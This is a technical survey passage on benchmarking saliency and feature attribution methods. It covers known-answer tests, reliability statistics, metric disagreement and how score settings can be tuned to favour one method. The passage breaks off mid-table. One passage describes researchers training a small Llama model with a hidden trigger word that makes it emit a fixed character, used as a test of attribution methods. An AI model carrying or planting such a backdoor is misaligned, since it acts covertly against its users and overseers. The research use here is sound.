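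The check mattered in a second experiment, where Yang and Kim put a dog in every training picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. The dog alone was enough to identify a bamboo forest, but removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests only from 97% to 78%. The network evidently used the bamboo too, so a map marking only the dog would have been wrong.

A designer can make a watermark the only feature that predicts the label by assigning labels at random and then stamping a watermark on each picture according to its label. Any network that does better than chance on new pictures must then be using the watermark, though perhaps only a few of its pixels.

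BAM's three scores ranked the attribution methods differently. One measures how often a method gives a region less credit when an unimportant object is pasted there than when it isn't. Another measures how often the credit for a region stays about the same after a dog-like patch, designed to leave the model's output almost unchanged, is added there.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a test that needs no special training. It joins pictures from several classes into a grid and measures whether the map for one class concentrates on that class's tiles. This tests where the attributions fall but not whether their sizes are right. It also assumes that the network finds its evidence in the expected tile. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, and the husky in the next tile is standing in snow, a faithful map for "wolf" will also mark the husky's tile. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023)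 add in *FunnyBirds* that the grid may be an off-distribution input.

### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects on a grey floor. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a correct saliency map should highlight that sphere. Because the question selects the object, a method can't succeed by highlighting whatever stands out. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly.

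The table shows the average share of attribution that landed on the target object, on target objects larger than 1,000 pixels, and on any object.

| Method | Target | Large target | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
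| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Arras and colleagues point out that this contradicts the randomisation tests, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed, and ROAR, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random. They suspect both kinds of test are too far removed from the prediction being explained.

About four fifths of the attribution that guided backpropagation placed on objects fell on the right one (0.58/0.72), a higher proportion than for Integrated Gradients. An edge filter would have marked all the objects. This fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that guided backpropagation does depend on the model when the task requires it.

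The order of the methods is less certain. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same correct answers they then used to score it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference value but only 0.27 with black, and the lower score would have put it below gradient times input. On large targets, the plain gradient overtook both Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM also improved on large targets, so resolution probably explains part of its failure. Samek, a co-author, also helped develop LRP, the method that ranked first.

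Their evidence that the network used the target is partly circular because it relies on the methods under test. They repeated the comparison on questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, and the best methods scored about the same. Repainting the object and seeing whether the answer changed would have been an independent check.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse and colleagues went further by using the model's own behaviour to define the correct answer. They drew 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They removed parts at random from half the training pictures, so that a bird without a beak would not be outside the training distribution. They then treated the drop in the class score when a part is removed as that part's true importance. The networks identified at least 98% of complete birds correctly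 and did no better than guessing once all five parts were gone. Removing background objects hardly changed their output.

The table gives the rank correlation between those drops and the attributions each method assigned to the five parts. The correlations are converted from the paper's 0-to-1 scale. The first two networks are convolutional, and RISE is the method that uses random masks.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
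|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The methods rank differently on each network. Retraining a network changed these correlations by up to about 0.06 for the two methods that Hesse and colleagues checked, so the small differences on ResNet-50 may be chance. The researchers' overall score averages this test with others, such as whether the map marks enough parts to identify the species. On that score, Grad-CAM led these four methods on VGG16 with 0.86 but got only 0.66 on the transformer, behind Integrated Gradients (0.82) and RISE (0.77), a change that is harder to attribute to chance.

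Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then into time series by tracing each outline and recording its distance from the centre. They also made tables with three columns. No method was best on every kind of data. RISE came closest to the correct answer on the time series, and the gradient came closest on the tables.

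Even though the correct map was known for the silhouettes, the ranking of methods depended on the measure used to compare each map with it. LIME's maps were the least similar to the correct one, scoring 0.29 against 0.38 for Integrated Gradients. But on a measure of how well a map separates important regions from unimportant ones, LIME was best with 0.93, while Integrated Gradients got 0.51, about what a random map would get.

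The gradient reached a similarity of 0.98 on the tables because the researchers lowered each feature by 0.01, rather than removing it, and recorded the change in the output. That change is close to the slope times 0.01, so the gradient was almost correct by definition, as it was for infidelity with small noise.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Researchers have to infer which features a trained network uses. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by choosing each small network's weights instead of training it, so that it performs one known operation. They liken the approach to unit tests, which programmers write to check one behaviour at a time. They also trained ordinary networks to do the same tasks for comparison.

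All seven methods in the study explained a weighted sum correctly or nearly correctly. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) for five of them on two harder tasks. In the first task, one feature can cancel another, and in the second, one feature acts as a switch that changes another's weight.

| Method | Cancelling, hand-set | Cancelling, trained | Switch, hand-set | Switch, trained |
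|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (without a penalty) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

These errors depend on the order in which the designers remove features, so they are less objective than they look. Suppose the switch c raises the weight of x from 1 to 3. With x = 2 and the switch on, the output is 6. The benchmark removes x first, so x gets 6 and c gets 0, because the switch has no effect without x. Removing c first would give 4 to c and 2 to x. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 4 to x and 2 to c. The benchmark counts this as an error even though the calculation is exact.

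In the cancelling task, the benchmark uses the opposite order and removes c first. If x = 5 and c cancels it, the output is 0, so c gets a credit of −5 and x gets 5. The Shapley values are −2.5 for c and 2.5 for x. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input give both features zero, because the cancellation keeps a hidden unit on the flat part of its ReLU. Either convention is defensible, but a method's error partly depends on whether it follows the benchmark's convention.

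KernelSHAP and the sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantities, so most of the gap between their errors must come from how the software samples. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's large errors to its use of a linear model to describe non-linear behaviour.

The benchmark exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, had a very large error on one task. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a popular library that applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. The error fell to zero when the step was applied at the right point.

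### What is the correct map for "A or B"?

If a model outputs 1 when feature A or feature B is present, and both are present, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The correct map therefore depends on how importance is defined, even though the model's behavior is fully known. The table compares this model with one that requires both features. Both models output 0 when neither feature is present.

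| Rule for the correct map | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only this feature is removed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Rise when only this feature is added | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Smallest sufficient set | A alone or B alone | A and B together |
| All features that carry information about the answer | A and B | A and B |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define importance by the first rule, which gives A and B the same credit as features the model ignores. Lee and colleagues flip all the inputs that support the answer and divide the change in output equally among those inputs. This method credits both A and B, but it produces the same map for "A or B" as for "A and B".

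Any method that meets two common conditions has this problem. The first is that features with identical roles, like A and B, get equal credit. The second is that the attributions add up to the change in output, which is 1 here. Each feature then gets ½ in both models, so the map can't show whether losing one feature would matter.

The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone with an unpaid debt or no fixed address, and an applicant has both problems. The first rule correctly predicts that paying the debt alone won't help her, but she might conclude that neither problem affected the decision. Naming one sufficient reason hides the other, and giving both equal credit wrongly suggests that paying the debt would get her halfway to a loan.

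The same difficulty arises in less artificial tests. Hesse and colleagues' 50 species are drawn from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and more than one set of parts may be sufficient. A map can do well on one of their scores by marking any sufficient set. On another, it loses points for marking parts whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. If a model computed exactly "A or B", a map marking A would do well on the first but lose points on the second.

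In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas built from AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), and added inputs that don't affect the result. One of their scores checks whether a smallest set of inputs sufficient to determine the result ranks above all the irrelevant inputs. Another covers every input that carries information about the result.

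Among 14 methods, Integrated Gradients did best on the first of these scores, but it failed in 26% of cases, compared with 45% for KernelSHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients tied for first overall with a method that combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, and Grad-CAM came twelfth. The order changed with the type of formula, with KernelSHAP ranking second on formulas that mixed AND with OR and second to last on those that also included XOR.

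Schwenke and Atzmueller's main results use networks that classified every test case correctly, but this doesn't prove that the networks ignored the irrelevant inputs. An irrelevant input might move the output from 0.97 to 0.99 without changing the answer, and a faithful map would assign it some importance. The two researchers acknowledge that such small errors remain. Setting the network's weights by hand, instead of training them, would remove these errors.

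### Suppressor variables

A feature that carries no information about the label by itself can also improve a model's predictions. Suppose a model has to detect whether a lamp is on. Feature x₁ measures the lamp's light plus daylight, and x₂ measures daylight alone. A sensible model computes x₁ − x₂, because subtracting x₂ removes the daylight from x₁. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

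If the lamp contributes 1 and daylight contributes 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. With zero as the reference value, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all credit x₁ with 4 and x₂ with −3. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) would count the −3 as a mistake, because it defines important features as those statistically related to the label. Many popular methods performed poorly on its benchmark.

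*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived the attributions mathematically for a linear problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. Several methods gave the suppressor a non-zero attribution when the features were correlated. The paper uses this result to challenge faithfulness as a standard of correctness.

But giving x₂ a score of zero would misdescribe the model, which subtracts it. A definition based on the label can also make the opposite mistake and credit a duplicate feature that the model ignores. The warning is still useful for readers of maps, because a doctor may take a bright patch on a scan for a sign of disease when the model uses it only to correct for the scanner.

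The rendered scenes could contain suppressors too. The lighting varies from picture to picture, and a network might use the grey floor to correct for it when naming an object's colour. A faithful map would then mark part of the floor, and CLEVR-XAI would count that as an error.

### Whether the orders carry over

The rankings these tests produce on cartoon birds or logic gates may not hold for a large model on photographs. Lee and colleagues address a small part of this concern by comparing hand-set networks with networks trained on the same tasks. On the cancelling task, sampled Shapley values had less than a third of the error of Integrated Gradients when the weights were hand-set, but the two methods were about level when the network was trained. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. On the switch task, Integrated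 Gradients had a perfect score with the hand-set network but not with the trained one.

A clear failure on a toy network shows that a method can go wrong in a certain way, but not how often, if at all, it does so in practice. The trained networks were also imperfect, so some apparent attribution errors may reflect differences between what the networks learned and the intended rule.

Some evidence suggests that rankings hold when the test changes. In CLEVR-XAI, the methods kept much the same order on complex questions, for which Arras and colleagues tried several definitions of the relevant objects. Hesse and colleagues found that using real backgrounds and textured parts left their analysis largely unaffected. Their conclusion about one network, which explains itself by comparing image patches, also matched that of Kim and colleagues' user study, and they argue that their findings appear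 to translate well to real data. But agreement about one model doesn't show that a whole ranking would transfer.

Lee and colleagues also tested language models. They trained two versions of a small Llama model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On both versions, removing one word at a time ranked first, followed by sampled Shapley values, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. This agreement is limited support, since both versions started from the same model and learned the same response.

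The sizes of the scores are more worrying, because the methods gave clear results on the model that least resembled a normal one. Both versions responded to the trigger every time, but removing one word at a time scored 0.078 on the first and a perfect 1.000 on the second. The second was trained more aggressively, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 8%, compared with about 50% for the original model.

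A method's rank varies widely between benchmarks. Integrated Gradients was second of ten methods in CLEVR-XAI and joint first of 14 on the logic gates, but last of five on the trigger-word test. Lee and colleagues note that the method's straight path passes through points between words that correspond to no text. Grad-CAM was last in CLEVR-XAI but first among the post-hoc methods on the bird test with VGG16. The benchmarks differ in their data, network, settings and definition of the correct answer, so comparing them can't show which of these differences causes the reversals.

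Someone who needs to explain a particular large model could train copies of it on images with different watermarks, remove the watermarks to confirm that each copy relies on its own, and check whether the explanation methods rank the same across copies. This would avoid generalizing from a toy network, but it would still test one decisive cue at a time, whereas ordinary photographs contain many redundant cues.

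## Whether the automatic scores are reliable and agree

Known-answer benchmarks rank explanation methods in different orders, and so do the scores for ordinary models. Researchers have therefore begun to test the scores themselves, using ideas from psychological testing. Psychologists have a similar problem because they can't check a questionnaire against direct observations of a trait such as anxiety. They ask whether the questionnaire is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure.

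An unreliable score can't be valid. If a score ranks LIME above Grad-CAM on one run and below it on the next, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one of the rankings is wrong. In the simplest model of a test, each result is the true value plus independent noise. If two runs then correlate at 0.25, neither can correlate with the truth at more than √0.25 = 0.5. But a reliable score may still be invalid. For example, counting the bright pixels in a map gives the same number every time but no information about the model.

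### An early test on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues applied these ideas to saliency maps in 2019. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They made maps with the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives only positive attributions). They used an edge filter as the control.

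The maps were scored with deletion, least-relevant-first deletion and faithfulness correlation. Each score was computed twice, once with pixels replaced by the dataset mean and once with pixels replaced by random colours. Both deletion tests stopped after replacing 100 of the 1,024 pixels.

Averaged over 10,000 images, deletion ranked gradient times input first when deleted pixels were filled with the mean, and SHAP first when they were filled with random colours. Least-relevant-first deletion gave the same order with both fills, but that order was roughly the reverse of the deletion order. It ranked the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition highest and gradient times input last. The edge filter doesn't use the model, so a score that ranks it at or near the top is not measuring faithfulness well.

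Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge filter gives its lowest values to flat areas of colour, and replacing some of those pixels removes little that the network uses. Second, gradient times input and SHAP produce negative attributions, so the test removes the most negative pixels first. Removing them should raise the network's output, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat a random order.

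### Does each image rank the methods alike?

Tomsett and colleagues then treated every image as a separate judge of the methods and measured how well the judges agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and about 0 if the rankings are random. Suppose four images rank three methods like this:

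| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With complete rankings and no ties, we can measure disagreement by squared differences in rank. Six pairs of images and three methods give 18 comparisons of one method's rank on two images. The squared differences add up to 14, so Dₒ = 14/18 = 0.78. Comparing every rank in the table with every other gives 66 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 96, so Dₑ = 96/66 = 1.45. Alpha is therefore 0.47, even though A ranks first on three of the four images.

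These are the values from the CIFAR-10 experiment:

| Score | Mean fill | Random colours | Mean fill, no edge filter | Random colours, no edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Deletion, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Deletion, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
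| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is below that. Most of the higher values also depend partly on the edge filter, which tended to be at the same end of the ranking from image to image. Without it, rankings of just the four real methods were less consistent across images.

An average ranking can be precise even when alpha is low, because 10,000 images are enough to estimate an average very accurately. But with a low alpha, the method that wins on average may not be the best one for the next photograph, which matters to someone who has to explain a single decision. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed, since the methods may be nearly equal, or one may be more faithful on some images and another on the rest.

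Tomsett and colleagues present their figures as an example of what can go wrong with one network, not as a general estimate. Later image benchmarks, including *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), used alpha for the same purpose.

### Do different scores agree?

To compare two scores, researchers usually compute a rank correlation. In the simplest version, they check whether both scores put the methods in the same order on one input. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example using a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The two scores are sufficiency and the share of words that must be removed, starting with the top-ranked, before the predicted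 label changes.

| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by words needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Removing one word at a time | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 18, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6·18/(4·15) = −0.8, and the best method by one score is the worst by the other.

Tomsett and colleagues instead took one method at a time and tested whether two scores rated the same images highly. Deletion and faithfulness correlation correlated at 0.00 to 0.34. The two kinds of deletion correlated at 0.11 for the edge filter and up to 0.77 for SHAP. A large drop is good in one kind and bad in the other, so a positive correlation means that images that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. Even deletion scores computed with the two different fills correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.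 They conclude that the scores generally don't measure the same thing.

Correlations across images can mislead, though. In this invented example, the numbers are average drops in the model's output:

| Image | Map A, most relevant first | Map A, least relevant first | Random map, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction hard to upset | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Typical | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Prediction easy to upset | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

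Both tests rank map A above the random map on every image, so they agree completely about which map is better. But map A's two columns have a correlation of 1 across the three images, which would count as total disagreement. The correlation reflects how easily each image's prediction changes, regardless of which pixels are removed first. Something similar probably happened on CIFAR-10, where frogs had better deletion scores than other classes but worse least-relevant-first scores. The reversed average rankings are better evidence that the tests conflict.

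In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) compared eight methods on ImageNet, using two networks. For ResNet-50, after they aligned the scores so that higher was always better, insertion and deletion had correlations between −0.64 and −0.72 across images. They conclude that the two scores define a good explanation in opposing ways. The earlier caution applies here too, because a picture that the network recognises from a few pixels will do well on insertion and badly on deletion with almost any map.

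They also found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between different settings of the same score, and inferred that settings have little effect on how explanations rank. The correlations show that the same images kept scoring well, but not that the methods kept their order. Blücher and colleagues compared the methods' order and found 17 different rankings across 40 deletion set-ups.

On average in the ImageNet study, methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, did better on insertion, and methods with fine, sparse maps did better on deletion. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the SmoothGrad maps, SmoothGrad's ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), which moved it from last of the eight methods to third. The pointing game was at most weakly correlated with every other score (−0.30 to 0.09).

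### Reliable scores that measure something else

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, obtained much higher alphas with a grid test. Each grid has two pictures of the target class and two of other classes. They treat positive attribution on the target pictures as correct and negative attribution there as a mistake, and the reverse for the other two pictures. Familiar measures of classification accuracy then apply:

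- Precision is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target pictures.
- Sensitivity is the share of attribution on the target pictures that is positive.
- Specificity is the share of attribution on the other pictures that is negative.

They compared Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos, a type of network built to explain itself. The table shows alpha for ResNet-50.

| Score | Cats and sports cars | Two similar dog breeds | All ImageNet classes |
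|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

The two dog breeds were meant to be a hard case, with features so similar that a good map has little reason to favour one picture over another. As expected, precision ranks the methods inconsistently. Sensitivity and specificity become almost perfectly reliable, presumably because they reflect how often each method produces negative numbers. B-cos produces hardly any, so it scores well on sensitivity and near zero on specificity whatever the picture shows. The two scores are therefore reliable but measure little about a method's faithfulness.

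Fresz and colleagues note that the scores usually rank the methods differently, and that a map marking a single pixel could get a perfect result. The ranking also depends on the network. LIME came first by precision on ResNet-50 but fifth on VGG11, an older network.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test scores with a procedure called MetaQuantus. It adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too small to change the predicted class, the score should still rank the methods in the same order. If the noise is large enough to change the class, the score should get worse. The overall result averages these two checks with two statistical comparisons of the scores before and after. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over noise in the image and in the weights:

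| Score | Ranks unchanged after small noise | Worse after large noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Model randomisation test | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Complexity (how widely a map spreads its attributions) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The ImageNet test ranked three methods, and a random reshuffle would leave a method in its place a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.34, so its ranking was no more stable after a barely visible change than chance would predict. Complexity kept its ranking perfectly, but it is computed from the map alone and can't measure whether the map describes the model.

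The large-noise check is harder to defend for faithfulness scores. After adding the noise, MetaQuantus makes a new map of the altered network, and a faithful map of that network should also score well. Hedström and colleagues warn that passing their tests doesn't make a score valid.

### Preferring a real explanation to a random one

To get closer to measuring validity, Chan and colleagues define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks explanation u above explanation v, given that u is more faithful. Nobody knows which of two ordinary explanations is more faithful, so they generate u with a real explanation method and fill v with random numbers. They prove that if u is less faithful than v in less than a fraction ε of these pairs, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

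Sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity of six scores for text classifiers, and they needed fewer runs of the model than the others. The worst two scores were those based on whether the predicted label changes.

This is a weak test, because a score could rank every real method above random numbers and still put the real methods in the wrong order. The assumption that real methods beat random ones can also be false. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments, several established methods did no better than random rankings of the pixels.

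*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) repeated the test with soft scores, which randomly mask parts of each word's embedding instead of removing whole words. The word's attribution determines how much of its embedding is masked.

| | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Chance would give 0.5, so only one of the four scores did better than chance, and only slightly. Some of the low values may come from ties, since a score that rates both explanations equally hasn't ranked the real one higher. The four scores also ranked the attribution methods differently.

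*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies diagnosticity to natural-language explanations. It edits the language model to control which explanation is more faithful, so it doesn't need to assume that a random explanation is worse.

### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest of these comparisons. LATEC covers 17 methods and 20 scores on images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as points in space), for 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness.

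Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks under different scores varied significantly less than random ranks would. On images, KernelSHAP usually passed this test, as did two methods that average over many reference inputs, Expected Gradients (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and DeepLIFT SHAP. Occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods passed in only about 27% of cases. A method that passes can still rank consistently low, and most of the faithfulness scores ranked KernelSHAP among the worst methods on images.

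The scores sometimes disagree sharply about the same method. On images, LRP ranked first of 17 methods on sufficiency but between 11th and 16th on the other ten faithfulness scores. A version of LRP for transformers, which also uses attention weights, ranked first on three scores and 16th or 17th on three others. The standard deviation of its 11 ranks is about 6.0, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to how researchers turn the idea of faithfulness into a specific score, not to faulty measurement.

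Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which they describe as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their table supports this for images but not for point clouds. On point clouds, Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected by chance. LIME, which was near the bottom on images, had the best average at 5.2.

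The average ranks for the medical scans need to be read with particular care. Three of the 11 faithfulness scores produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, and that ranking closely follows the order in which the table lists them. This could happen if the three scores produced ties or missing values. Leaving out these three scores moves Expected Gradients from fourth to second in the average ranking.

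*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) shows a smaller version of the same conflict. It compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to tables, with each column's mean as the replacement value. The paper groups the results by model accuracy and by whether the models classified the cases correctly.

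| Score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate, a correlation (higher is better) | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Selectivity, a form of deletion (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |

The ranges are for the group averages. Feature ablation does much better than the other two methods on the first score, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the method and the score both changing features and recording the result. All three methods have similar selectivity scores. Pereira and colleagues judge LIME the most stable overall because feature ablation occasionally had very large swings.

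KernelSHAP's instability may be partly sampling noise. The study used 200 samples per explanation, and the datasets had 93 columns on average. With so few samples, two runs on the same row could give noticeably different attributions.

### Choosing the score that favours a method

These conflicts make it easy to present a method favorably. On images in LATEC, at least five of the 17 methods each ranked first on at least one faithfulness score. The inventors of any of these five could report only that score and truthfully say their method ranked first. Klein and colleagues observe that studies typically use only one or two scores for each property.

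The settings of a single score give almost as much freedom. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, using handwritten digits and a faithfulness score for which lower is better. They changed only what replaces the removed pixels.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Gradient | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

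LRP moves from last to first when the fill changes. Both fills are common in published work, so a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to object.

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an attack that someone could automate. The attacker lists the settings that reviewers would accept and picks the one that maximises

F(favoured method) − Σ F(other methods)

F is the score, defined so that higher is better. The settings include how many pixels to remove at each step, what to fill them with, how to summarise the curve, and how to rescale attributions. Scores that compare a map with a marked region have at most one setting, so they are harder to manipulate, but they have the problems of human ground truth.

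The demonstration was deliberate and doesn't show that anyone has cheated, but honest researchers can get the same result by trying several settings and keeping the one that seems to work. Suppose five methods are equally good and each setting ranks them at random. With ten independent settings, a given method has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of ranking first at least once. Real settings give correlated results, so the true chance is lower.

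Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under many settings and combining the ranks, which makes it harder to favor a method by choosing a convenient setting. Researchers still have to decide which settings to include. Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of new methods to report several scores and investigate why they differ.

### Orderings that recur

Few orderings survive a change of study. Two that several studies support are reversed in LATEC:

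| Ordering | Supported by | Reversed by |
|---|---|---|
| LRP above Integrated Gradients | Arras and colleagues; Blücher and colleagues; Fresz and colleagues | Klein and colleagues, on images |
| Integrated Gradients level with or above gradient times input | Arras and colleagues; Hesse and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Klein and colleagues, on all three kinds of data |

The support for the second ordering comes from known-answer tests, and in the test by Arras and colleagues that support depends on a suitable reference value. LATEC's order is an average over removal scores and similar measures. Klein and colleagues suspect that the LRP rules they used concentrated attribution on too few features, so a different version of LRP might have done better.

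SHAP's ranking also varies between studies. Fresz and colleagues recommend it along with LRP for ImageNet, but KernelSHAP is near the bottom of LATEC's faithfulness ranking for images. Klein and colleagues found that methods that approximate Shapley values differed widely in performance, so a result for one version of SHAP may not apply to another.

Rankings are more stable when the scores and the kind of data stay fixed. In LATEC, they stayed mostly the same across datasets and network architectures. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and LRP between convolutional networks and transformers. A developer could therefore learn something from a benchmark on similar data, if its scores measure what the developer cares about.

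Two other recurring patterns concern the match between a method and a test. Methods that remove features tend to do well on tests that remove the same features in a similar way, as feature ablation did on the tables and Shapley values did in Blücher and colleagues' comparison. Coarse maps also tend to do well on insertion. This happened in the segmentation benchmark described earlier and in Vandersmissen and Oramas's experiments, where blurred versions of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored better on insertion than the originals.

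## Whether a single best ranking can exist

Explanation methods tend to score best on tests that resemble them because of how the scores are built. This is one reason to doubt that any general ranking of the methods exists. Researchers have given two others. One is a theorem limiting what a large family of methods can reveal, and the other is an argument that "faithful" doesn't determine what to measure until someone specifies how the explanation will be used.

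### Why a perturbation test has a built-in winner

Suppose a test changes an input x by a random amount d and checks how well a map φ predicts the change in the model's output. With squared error, the score is

E[(φ·d − (f(x + d) − f(x)))²]

This is infidelity with the sign of the change reversed. The model and the input are fixed, so only φ can vary, and we can find the best map by setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero:

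E[d dᵀ] · φ = E[d · (f(x + d) − f(x))]

If d varies in every direction, exactly one φ solves this equation, and every other map scores worse. Rawal and colleagues point out that anyone could define this solution as a new explanation method, which would score best by definition. Often this solution is a method that already exists.

Take independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² for every feature. The matrix E[d dᵀ] is then σ² times the identity, and the solution becomes

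φᵢ = E[∂f(x + d)/∂xᵢ]

For Gaussian noise, the best map is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which SmoothGrad estimates. In the three-feature model, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes (0.63, 3, 5) the best map. As the noise vanishes, the best map becomes the gradient, which is why the gradient scored best in the earlier small-noise test. Rawal and colleagues identify the Gaussian case with LIME, but it matches C-LIME, a later variant for continuous features, better than the original LIME, which switches off patches of the image.

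Tests that switch features off rank different explanations first, depending on which removals they include. In the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with zero as the reference value, removing x₁ alone, x₂ alone or both lowers the score by 1 in each case.

| Removals in the test | Best map |
|---|---|
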